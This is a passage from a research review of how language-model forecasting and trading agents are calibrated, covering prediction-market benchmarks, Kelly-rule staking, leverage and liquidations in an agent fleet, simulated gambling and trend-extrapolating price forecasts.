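An agent that is underconfident in its top pick can still be overconfident in the bets it makes, because the probabilities for a match have to add up to 100 per cent. Claude's accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence in its top pick was about 55 per cent, and those picks were right 66 per cent of the time. It therefore gave about 45 per cent to the other outcomes, which happened only 34 per cent of the time. Draws and outsiders look like good value to an agent with those beliefs. Claude mentioned the betting odds in every forecast and still placed more than half its bets against the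 favourite, losing 24 per cent of the money it staked on those bets.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups of models were about equally accurate, at 64 to 69 per cent on KalshiBench and 65 to 68 per cent at the World Cup. Their confidence differed, averaging 74 to 82 per cent on KalshiBench and roughly 55 to 59 per cent at the World Cup.

The most likely reason is that the World Cup agents could look up the odds. Their probabilities for the first-named team followed the bookmakers' almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Market odds tend to be well calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which events happened about as often as forecast. An agent that stays close to the market's probability will therefore be well calibrated too, even if it adds no information of its own.

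Other tests on the same exchange support this explanation. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave models both news and current prices for 1,367 Kalshi events. The ECE of the five models they highlight was between 0.041 and 0.067, slightly better than the market's 0.069. The models and questions differed from Nel's, so this isn't a controlled comparison. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) comes closer to one. It studied contracts on whether a company would use a certain word in an earnings call, and found that models were better calibrated when the prompt included the market's probability.

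Without odds, the errors look more like those on KalshiBench. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, with no prices and no web search. They split Claude Opus's Brier score on recent questions into three parts:

0.193 = 0.012 (miscalibration) − 0.034 (ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones) + 0.215 (how uncertain the events were)

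The miscalibration part is an average of squared gaps, and its square root is about 0.11, close to Claude's ECE on KalshiBench. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only from 0.193 to 0.181, so most of Claude's error came from not knowing what would happen.

Visible odds can explain why the World Cup agents weren't badly overconfident, but not why they were underconfident. The best explanation for their underconfidence is that favourites had an unusually good tournament. The bookmakers' odds looked underconfident too, since teams they put at about 48 per cent won 62 per cent of the time, and teams at about 62 per cent won 78 per cent. The agents' picks were right about 7 to 12 percentage points more often than their stated confidence implied. Over 104 matches, luck typically moves the share of correct picks by four or five points, so the gap is suggestive for a single agent.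 The four agents made nearly identical picks, so their results aren't four separate pieces of evidence.

Yang and colleagues found some further evidence of caution, in that models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market. But they checked this on contracts that paid out, where a bolder forecast always looks better in hindsight.

The type of question may matter too, although sport does not seem especially easy to forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better on sport than on KalshiBench as a whole, but sport was the worst category for three of the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested. Open-ended questions seem harder. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had agents search a news archive and propose their own answers to 330 questions about early 2026. Making no forecast scores zero, and a calibrated forecaster can expect to score at least zero. The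 open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored below zero, so they must have put too much probability on wrong answers. The same models scored above zero in software that the experimenters designed for forecasting, which suggests that an agent's owner can correct some of the overconfidence without changing the model.

Even very good calibration does not guarantee a profit, because an agent's forecasts must also contain information that the price doesn't already reflect. GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 in Yang and colleagues' test, but a simple rule that used its forecasts to bet a dollar on each contract got back an average of 94 cents.

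### Whether a stake is a better signal

If stated confidence is unreliable, making a model risk something might reveal more. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. In half of the runs they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins of an invented currency on each prediction, at even odds, starting with a million coins. Betting raised accuracy from 79.1 to 81.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The size of the stake was more informative:

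| Stake (coins) | Number of bets | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8 |

This shows that the size of a bet carries information about whether the model is right, but not that it works better than a stated probability, because Todasco never asked the models for one. Some of the pattern comes from timing. In the first of four rounds, the 150 bets could average at most about 6,700 coins. By the last round, the models had won enough to average about 29,000, and their accuracy had risen from 75 to 87 per cent. Large bets were therefore more common in later rounds, when the models were more often right anyway. Some bets were also easy to win, since four of the six models had answered at least 90 per cent of the questions correctly.

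Stakes are harder to interpret in a real market. At even odds, a bettor should stake more the more confident she is. At market odds, her stake should depend on how far her probability exceeds the price (the idea behind the Kelly rule), which can mean betting more on an outsider than on a near-certain favourite. Among the World Cup agents, Grok's stakes rose closely with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85), while Claude's fell slightly as its confidence rose (−0.20). Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, which left little room for its stakes to vary with its confidence.

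### How tuning affects confidence

Tuning a model to give answers that people like seems to make it overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared models before and after tuning on 22,267 factual questions. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. These results may not carry over to trading agents, because the models are small and their confidence was measured from word probabilities rather than stated figures.

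The change has at least two plausible causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work showing that reward models, the programs that score answers during tuning in place of human raters, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. It also reports that this tuning can harm calibration even while accuracy improves.

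*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models also became more overconfident when rewarded for solving maths problems with checkable answers, so human ratings aren't the only cause of overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in three ways on the same data. The ECE was 0.034 after training on examples of correct answers and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives rewards. Tuning on preferred answers gave a result similar to reinforcement learning.

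How overconfident a model becomes may depend mostly on what its training reward measures. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on being correct, and less so when it also depended on their stated confidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B with rewards based on five scoring rules, and the logarithmic score, which penalizes near-certain mistakes very heavily, produced the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a fairly small model on about 2,100 forecasting questions, which cut its ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, below that of every leading model in the comparison. Developers can therefore reduce a model's overconfidence by making calibration part of the training goal.

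### Longer reasoning and newer models

Nel suggested that long reasoning makes models overconfident because they build up arguments for their first guess. KalshiBench can't test this because it didn't run any model both with and without extended reasoning, and the strongest evidence for the idea was GPT-5.2's doubtful ECE. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, varied the amount of reasoning, using 47 trick questions and a small Llama model. They argue that too much reasoning causes overconfidence, but the ECE they report fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points throughout. The ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent.

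Better evidence on how reasoning affects confidence is mixed. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning sharply reduced accuracy while confidence stayed high. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that models that work with images became more confident on average when they reasoned step by step, but were less confident when their reasoning was longer, probably because harder questions need more reasoning.

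More reasoning has mostly helped in forecasting. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort, and both its accuracy and its Brier-based score improved before levelling off at the highest levels. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), an ordinary search agent running on GPT-5.4 did much worse at low effort on 90 Polymarket questions. Both results concern overall forecast quality, which can improve even if calibration doesn't.

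The newest systems forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records, but it relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024.

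Calibration still varies widely among the best models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal overall scores, but expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.110 and 0.058, respectively. Claude Opus models have had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.12 in three tests. But Claude Opus was overconfident on KalshiBench and underconfident on the World Cup, so correcting for one error could have made the other worse.

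## How conviction turns into position size, leverage and exits

A trader loses money on a wrong probability only after betting on it, and the loss depends on the size of the bet. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) cites evidence that human investors adjust their portfolios only weakly in response to the returns they say they expect. The language model agents in its simulated market followed their own forecasts much more closely, so an agent's overconfidence is more likely than a person's to affect the positions it takes.

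### What overconfidence costs under the Kelly rule

The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes a bettor's capital grow fastest over a long series of bets. For an even-money bet, where a win pays as much as a loss costs, that stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of her capital, where p is her probability of winning. She stakes 10 per cent if p is 55 per cent and nothing if p is 50 per cent.

Suppose the true chance is 55 per cent but an agent believes it is 70. It stakes 40 per cent of its capital each time, and its average growth per bet, in logarithmic terms, is

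0.55 × ln(1.4) + 0.45 × ln(0.6) = −0.045.

The agent's capital shrinks by about 4.4 per cent a bet, but would grow by about 0.5 per cent at the correct stake. The agent is right to take these bets, since each has a positive expected profit. It loses money because one win and one loss at this stake leave it with 1.4 × 0.6 = 84 per cent of what it had. The table shows the results for other beliefs when the true chance of winning is 55 per cent.

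| Believed chance (%) | Stake (% of capital) | Growth per bet (%) | Typical result of 50 bets, starting with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 | 5 | +0.4 | $121 |
| 55 | 10 | +0.5 | $128 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.0 | $99 |
| 70 | 40 | −4.4 | $11 |
| 80 | 60 | −14.3 | 5 cents |

Five points of overconfidence cancel all the growth, and the models on KalshiBench were overconfident by 4.5 to 16 points. Five points of underconfidence also cancel the growth, but only because the agent stops betting, so it risks no money. If the agent staked $10 on every bet regardless of its confidence, believing its chance of winning was 70 per cent instead of 55 would not change its returns.

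Most real bets are not at even money. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the general rule, which is to stake (rp − (1 − p)) / r of the capital, where r is the profit on a winning $1 bet. They also give a formula for growth at fair odds:

growth = D(truth, price) − D(truth, belief)

Here D is the relative entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. An agent's capital therefore grows only if its beliefs are closer to the truth than the market's price is. In the example, the growth is 0.005 − 0.050 = −0.045. Many professional bettors protect themselves by staking a fixed fraction of what the rule recommends. A quarter of the overconfident agent's 40 per cent is 10 per cent, which happens to be the correct stake.

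### How the models choose their stakes

Language models can describe the Kelly rule but often fail to apply it. Grady and colleagues had five models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, with five runs each and a starting balance equivalent to £100,000. All five models lost money on average, with average losses ranging from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with no money. Nearly every model discussed the rule in its reasoning, and in seven runs the model wrote code for it but never used the code when betting. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct version but ended up accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98 per cent of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

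The models lost money mainly because their probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers' on the bets they placed, and bad staking made the losses worse. The odds also included a bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the only models that never went broke, both used systematic staking rules. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

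The Kelly rule also determines which bets to make, and this can do harm even when the stakes are small. Under the rule, an agent bets only when its probability is higher than the odds imply, so it ends up backing outcomes it has overrated. In *JockeyBench* (2026), a test of betting on horse races, seven of nine models underestimated how often their top picks would win when they forecast races directly, but all nine overestimated the horses they backed under the rule. GLM-5.3-Flash gave those horses an average chance of 16.8 per cent, but only 5.2 per cent of them won. It lost 56 per cent of the money it staked and would have lost 55 per cent with equal stakes, so almost none of the loss came from bet sizes. Claude's bets on outsiders in Ding and colleagues' World Cup test fit the same pattern.

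A model's stake may also have little to do with the confidence it reports. In the bitcoin trade described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported 72 per cent confidence. The trade would gain about $1,840 at its target price and lose about $1,030 at its stop, the price at which Claude would abandon it. If 72 per cent was the chance of reaching the target first, the Kelly rule called for risking 56 per cent of the account. Claude risked 10 per cent, which is what the rule would prescribe if that chance were about 42 per cent.

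Sizing positions directly from a model's stated confidence is risky too. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, had nine small models read news headlines and predict whether share prices would rise or fall. They made each position proportional to 2p − 1, where p was the model's stated confidence. They then used 2021 data to scale the positions for a target volatility (how much the portfolio's value fluctuates) of 5 per cent a year. In 2022 and 2023, the volatility of the portfolio run on Qwen2.5-7B was 2.3 to 2.8 times the target.

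Singh and Rezaeimanesh then replaced each stated confidence with the model's 2021 accuracy at that confidence level, and reset the scale to match. The return of a portfolio combining all nine models rose from 3.9 to 12.9 per cent a year. Most of the advantage of recalibration disappeared when software adjusted the positions each month to keep volatility near the target, so an owner can limit the damage from overconfidence by monitoring risk without correcting the confidence. The models predicted the next session's direction correctly only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent for always guessing the more common direction, so the high returns are not evidence of forecasting skill.

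Confidence is sometimes a good guide to size. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026), models split a large order for shares into smaller ones over a period. When they were more confident, they concentrated the order more and got better prices. Larger bets were also right more often in Todasco's invented currency. But a model that splits up an order has to trade the same total whatever it believes, so overconfidence can't increase the amount at risk.

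### The DXAP fleet

Leverage exposes a trader to liquidation, the forced closing of a position. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 of collateral at 10 times leverage. A 10 per cent fall in the price would use up the collateral, so the exchange might liquidate the position after a 9 per cent fall.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents use leverage in the DXAP fleet. Users created the fleet's 500 to 599 agents on a platform run by DX Research Group, the researchers' own company. The agents traded about 100 perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from 8 June to 15 August 2026. Most had paper accounts, which started with an imaginary $10,000 and traded at live prices. Users set five sliders, including ones for risk and trading frequency, and could write a strategy in their own words.

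The agents did worse than human retail traders on the same exchange:

| | DXAP agents | Human retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on a rise | 78% | 60% |
| Median position as a share of the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |

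Relative to account size, the agents' positions were more than four times as large as the humans'. The gap in win rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four days in August and 353 round trips by the agents. The agents bet on rising prices more often than the humans did, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt them more. The human sample also came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

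Between 8 June and 26 July the fleet lost $217,000, including a fee of 5.5 basis points on each purchase and sale. Without fees, it would still have lost $148,000, so fees explain about a third of the loss. Among American households, by contrast, trading costs explained almost all of the gap in returns between those that traded most and those that traded little. Trading less would have helped the fleet, but most of the loss came from trades that lost money before fees.

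One weakness was that the agents did not reduce leverage in volatile markets. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours:

| Typical hourly price move (%) | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated (%) | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7 | −11 |
| 0.49 | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2 | −34 |
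| 0.70 | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6 | −45 |
| 0.94 | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9 | −49 |
| 1.22 | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6 | −55 |
| 1.75 | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3 | −98 |

At 5 times leverage, a price move of about 20 per cent against the trader uses up the collateral. If hourly moves are independent, a 20 per cent move is about 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group but only 2.3 times a typical daily move in the most volatile group. The same leverage is therefore much riskier in a volatile market, where the agents also tended to take larger positions.

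The model's conviction seems to have little effect on leverage. Each step up on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and when users specified a figure in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely. Users mostly set leverage in advance, and the agents kept to it when the market changed.

Liquidations were also concentrated among agents with certain settings. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and had the frequency slider at its maximum held about 11 per cent of all positions but had 128 of the liquidations, so they lost nearly one in five of their positions this way. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. However, users chose their own settings, and those who wanted the most frequent trading may also have asked for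 more risk in other ways.

### Buying after rises and failing to keep gains

The agents tended to buy what had just gone up. Markets that had risen by more than 0.75 per cent in the past hour were about two and a half times as common among the agents' entries as they were overall. In the four hours before a typical entry, the price had moved 137 basis points in the direction of the bet. In the four hours after, it moved 7 basis points the other way, a reversal that could be chance. Among markets already rising, the agents' choices did 8 basis points worse over the next hour than random choices.

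The agents' display explains part of this pattern. It listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded contracts, and 46.5 per cent of entries were in these nine, compared with 8.9 per cent for random choices. Agents picked the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the display did not show. Little else changes between third and fourth place, so this is good evidence that the display itself affected what agents bought.

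Barton and colleagues also argue that the agents failed to keep their gains. They found that 43 per cent of positions were up at least 3 per cent at some point within 24 hours of entry, and almost half of those closed at a loss. But if prices had moved at random with the volatilities in the table above, about 42 per cent of positions would have reached a 3 per cent gain within a day, so the figure does not show that the agents found good trades and then wasted them. The typical round trip in August lasted two hours, so some of the peaks may have come after the agent had sold.

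### Why stating the risk failed and automatic orders helped

DX Research Group tried to reduce liquidations with a prompt that required the model to calculate and state, before trading, how far the price could move without triggering liquidation. The agents did so in 45 per cent of entries, but their position sizes did not change. When they stated the distance, 5.8 per cent of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 per cent when they did not. Agents with aggressive strategies may have been more likely to state the distance, so stating it probably did not cause the extra liquidations.

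The agent probably failed because the user's settings had already fixed the leverage, so a correct calculation could affect the decision only if the agent departed from those settings. Grady and colleagues' football bettors similarly discussed the Kelly rule and then staked a different amount from the one it gave.

Automatic exit orders execute even when the model fails to act on its own analysis. Barton and colleagues compared each position's actual result with the result it would have had under a stop-loss 2 per cent below the entry price and a profit target 4 per cent above it (reversed for bets on a fall). The automatic orders would have improved results by an average of 39 basis points per position (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 57). About 60 per cent of the gain came from the 205 positions that ended in liquidation, because the stop would have closed them much earlier. Wider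 stops in the most volatile markets made results worse.

This remedy limited the losses but did not make the agents profitable. Of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested, the best still lost 9.5 basis points per position. Random entries would lose about as much, because a round trip cost 11 basis points in fees.

The improvement might be smaller in another season. If past price moves do not predict later ones, a stop narrows the range of results but leaves the average before fees unchanged. The 39 basis points therefore suggest that positions already 2 per cent behind tended to keep losing that summer. A narrower range would still help a trader whose gains and losses compound, for the same reason that smaller stakes helped in the Kelly example.

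Automatic orders also protect a position only if they reach the exchange. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend sending the trade and its protective orders as a single order, and having the software reduce leverage when volatility rises.

### Whether settings matter more than the model

Barton and colleagues conclude that the settings and software around a model determine its behaviour more than the model does. The sliders and the list of gainers support this, but the fleet did not allow a proper comparison of models because 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July used the same one, Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers therefore gave 416 saved trading situations to three leading models, whose scores were almost identical. But all three chose about as well as chance, so their scores would have been close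 even if the models differed in other ways. They differed in consistency. When they had to choose a trade and were given the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of cases and the two Qwen models in 90 to 95 per cent.

Other evidence is mixed on how much the base model matters. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), changing the base model within one agent design made little difference to returns, while the same model's returns varied widely between designs. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. But Nof1 gave every model in Alpha Arena the same prompt, and Qwen3 Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* also found that models differed in risk-taking and position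 management when they traded currencies for six weeks under identical conditions.

These results are compatible if the base model matters most when the owner leaves the decision open. Alpha Arena let each model choose its own position size, while DXAP users could set the risk with a slider. Even a written instruction can work if it is specific enough, as Wang's rule about holding cash did. In the DXAP fleet, however, a user's written strategy often overrode the frequency slider, whereas in DX Terminal Pro, an earlier tournament by the same company, the sliders limited what the written strategy could do.

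DX Research Group studied its own product, and its conclusion favours investment in trading software, which it builds. But it also reported that its users' agents lost money, and it has retracted three of its earlier findings. The bigger problem is that most of the trading was simulated. The simulator ignored slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price a trader gets, which can be large when a stop is triggered in a falling market. It also left out funding, the regular payments between traders on opposite sides of a perpetual future, and it liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have. With real money, the fleet would probably have lost more and had more liquidations.

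### Gambling experiments

Users set most of the leverage in the DXAP fleet, so it provides little evidence about the stakes that models choose for themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied those choices with a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so a player lost 10 per cent of each bet on average and the Kelly stake was zero. Six models started with $100 and could stop at any time. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could bet between $5 and $100.

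With fixed bets, each model went bankrupt in at most about 3 per cent of games. When the models chose their own bets, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 per cent of games, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate. After a loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent when the bet was fixed and the share rose only because the balance shrank.

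Larger bets only partly explain the bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues reran three of the models with the same maximum bet in both versions. In the fixed version, every bet was the maximum, yet the models went bankrupt 7 to 45 percentage points more often when they could choose a smaller amount. GPT-4o mini bet only $15 to $20 on average when it could bet up to $70, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds. This resembles overtrading because the harm came from many moderate bets, each with an expected loss.

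A further test on Llama suggests that being able to choose a new stake after a loss matters most. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5 per cent when it chose a stake once and kept it, and 85 per cent when it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round. Part of the difference may come from the rules, since a player who loses $70 out of $100 no longer has enough to repeat the bet.

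Asking models to set their own profit target also roughly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19 to 36 per cent, in a separate game with three losing gambles and an option to leave. The models often raised the target as they played, so it did not get them to stop. Telling them to maximise their reward did not have this effect in that game. On the slot machine, an explicit instruction to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies caused by letting models choose their own bets. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

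In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) ran a related experiment in which GPT-4.1 chose its own bets and could play up to 50 rounds. As a poor person with $50, it played 37 rounds on average and bet about 13.5 per cent of its starting money each time. As a rich person with $10,000, it usually stopped at the first round. The prompts told the poor character to "take calculated risks" and the rich one to "avoid unnecessary risk". This is a simpler explanation for the difference than Dubedy's comparison to people's willingness to take risks when they are behind.

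The same experiment gives better evidence that the model learned little from its results. The model rated the fairness of a machine that won half the time at 60 out of 100, and one that won only 35 per cent of the time at 54. When playing the poor character, it hardly changed its estimate of the risk from the first round to the last.

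## Trend-chasing forecasts, the disposition effect and trading volume

The agents in the DXAP fleet tended to buy what had just risen, but their display pointed them towards the biggest gainers, so their trades don't show the models' own price forecasts. Researchers who directly ask models for forecasts mostly find extrapolation, meaning the models forecast that a recent price trend will continue.

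### Forecasts from past returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*) found that ChatGPT gave too much weight to recent performance, as people do. Over short periods, though, real shares tend to give back part of a recent gain. In a similar test, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*) gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. An extra 10 percentage points of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 3.9 points, and earlier months had smaller effects.

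They then trained the model further on return histories from 2001 to 2011, each paired with the return that followed. In a test on 2016 to 2024, an extra 10 points of return in the latest month now lowered the forecast by 1.2 points. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

Gao and colleagues also used artificial series of numbers, because nobody knows what the right forecast for a real share would have been. In these series, they set how much of each value carried over to the next. Before the extra training, the model overreacted to new values in every series, and most strongly where past values carried no information about the next one. People show the same pattern of errors in this task. After the training, the overreaction was too small to distinguish from zero.

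Larger models may extrapolate less. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used similar artificial series and found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the carry-over about correctly, while smaller models from the same companies overestimated it. All of these models are now old, however. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) found extrapolation in a group of four models that included the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prices were random, so the latest return did not predict the next one. Even when the prompt described a rational investor, a return 10 points above average raised the forecast by 4.4 points, compared with about 6 for people.

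### A market where the right price is known

*Dissecting AI Trading*, by Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui, put fourteen models into simulated markets to study what happens when agents trade on their forecasts and move the price, which a forecasting test doesn't show. Most of the markets' features come from experiments that economists designed in the 1980s for human participants.

Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earned 5 per cent interest a round, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. After 20 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The fundamental value (what an asset is worth given the payments it is expected to make) was therefore always 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, the price at which a share earns the same 5 per cent as cash on average. The experimenters told the agents in the prompt that the value was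 always exactly 14.

In each round, the agents read the market's recent history and their own notes, wrote out their reasoning, forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead, and submitted orders to buy or sell. A call auction then matched the orders at the single price at which the most shares could trade. The agents could not borrow money or sell shares they didn't own. Some markets had 20 agents running on one model, and others had 24 agents split equally between two models.

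Although the agents knew the share was worth 14, the average price rose above that in the early rounds and later came back down. DeepSeek V3's agents kept the price at 14 almost throughout, while in the markets of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B it was typically more than 10 units away. Agents running Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Llama 3.1 70B, kept the price very close to 14.

The agents' forecasts followed recent returns. The table gives the weight on each past return after controlling for the agent, the round and the market. A weight of 0.121 means that a past return 10 percentage points higher added 1.21 percentage points to the forecast return.

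| Past return | Forecast for the current round | Two rounds ahead | Five rounds ahead | Ten rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 0.121 | 0.347 | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| One round earlier | 0.212 | 0.413 | 0.488 | 0.380 |
| Two rounds earlier | 0.182 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| Three rounds earlier | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.128 | −0.081 |

Ouyang and Sui emphasise that the weight on the latest return grows with the horizon, from 0.121 for the current round to 0.608 for ten rounds ahead (0.438 with the full controls). They read this as agents turning short-term trends into long-term ones, but a larger weight is natural because the longer forecasts cover the total return over more rounds. If the price has risen by 10 per cent in each of the last four rounds, the weights in the table add about 6 percentage points to the forecast for the current round, 14 for five rounds ahead and 9 for ten.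 The agents therefore forecast that the trend would continue for a few rounds and then partly reverse.

It is also unclear how wrong these forecasts were. The agents earned a bonus for predicting the market price, which could stay above 14 for many rounds. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, the price tended to rise in the next round, so forecasts that followed the trend might often have been right. Ouyang and Sui define the forecast errors but report no test of them. Gao and colleagues compare forecasts with a known standard, so their results are better evidence that extrapolation is a mistake.

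Some agents seem to have knowingly overpaid. Ouyang and Sui had DeepSeek score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 on each of twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for planning to resell at a higher price was 0.21 higher than at other times.

### From forecast to order

An extrapolated forecast can do harm only if an agent trades on it. In these markets, an agent whose forecast return for the current round was 10 percentage points higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. The same difference in its ten-round forecast raised the probability by about 2 percentage points.

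Ouyang and Sui suggest that human investors follow their forecasts less closely because trading costs money, they put it off, or they aren't paying attention. An agent has none of these obstacles, since the software prompts it for orders every round. Ouyang and Sui also suggest that writing the forecast down influences the order. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. The required format put the forecasts just before the orders, so when a model decided whether to buy at 16, the text already included its forecast of 18 for the next price.

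This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the order of the two steps. It also didn't measure people and agents on the same scale, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Zheng (*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, 2026) did vary the order and found that models don't always act on the beliefs they write down. Eight GPT models chose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock paid $10 three times in four and a bad one once in four, and the models had to work out from the payments which kind they had. The stock's expected payment exceeds $3 only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be good.

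Before each choice, the models looked at an image, such as a smiling basketball player, and described what it brought to mind. They were told that the image had nothing to do with the investment, but positive images still led them to choose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often than negative images did. Their stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones. The gap between belief and choice remained when the models had to state a probability before choosing. They would have earned significantly more by following their own probabilities.

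However, when the probability question came directly after the image, the image affected the probabilities too. This supports the idea that recent text steers what a model writes next, whether that text is a forecast or an irrelevant memory. The GPT-5 models had a smaller gap between belief and choice, so newer agents may follow their forecasts more reliably.

### Disagreement and volume

If every agent made the same forecast and held the same portfolio, none would have a reason to trade with another. Ouyang and Sui measured disagreement as the spread of the agents' average forecasts and found that rounds with more disagreement had more trading. With full controls, a one-unit increase in disagreement was associated with a 216.8-unit increase in the value of trades.

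That figure is large because it is for a full unit of disagreement, far more than these markets usually had. The constants in the regressions imply an average disagreement of about 0.044 and an average volume of about 75 units a round, or four or five shares out of at least 80. Going from no disagreement to the average amount would therefore add only about 10 units of volume. Disagreement alone explained about 3 per cent of the variation in volume, and adding controls for the market the agents were in raised this to 57 per cent.

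In the markets run on DeepSeek V3 and on Llama 3.3 70B, the identical agents must have hardly traded, because their wealth was the same to within a rounding error. Dividends were always either more or less than the interest on 14 units of cash, so any agents that had traded with each other would soon have had different amounts of wealth. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem predicts this outcome for rational traders, though these agents may have reached it simply by writing the same orders.

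A shared base model did not always have this effect. The agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet each started with wealth of 156 units, and their later wealth typically differed from the average by about 19 units. Small random differences in what the agents wrote could have grown through their notes and portfolios. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), an earlier experiment of this kind, found that the agents' results were more alike than people's.

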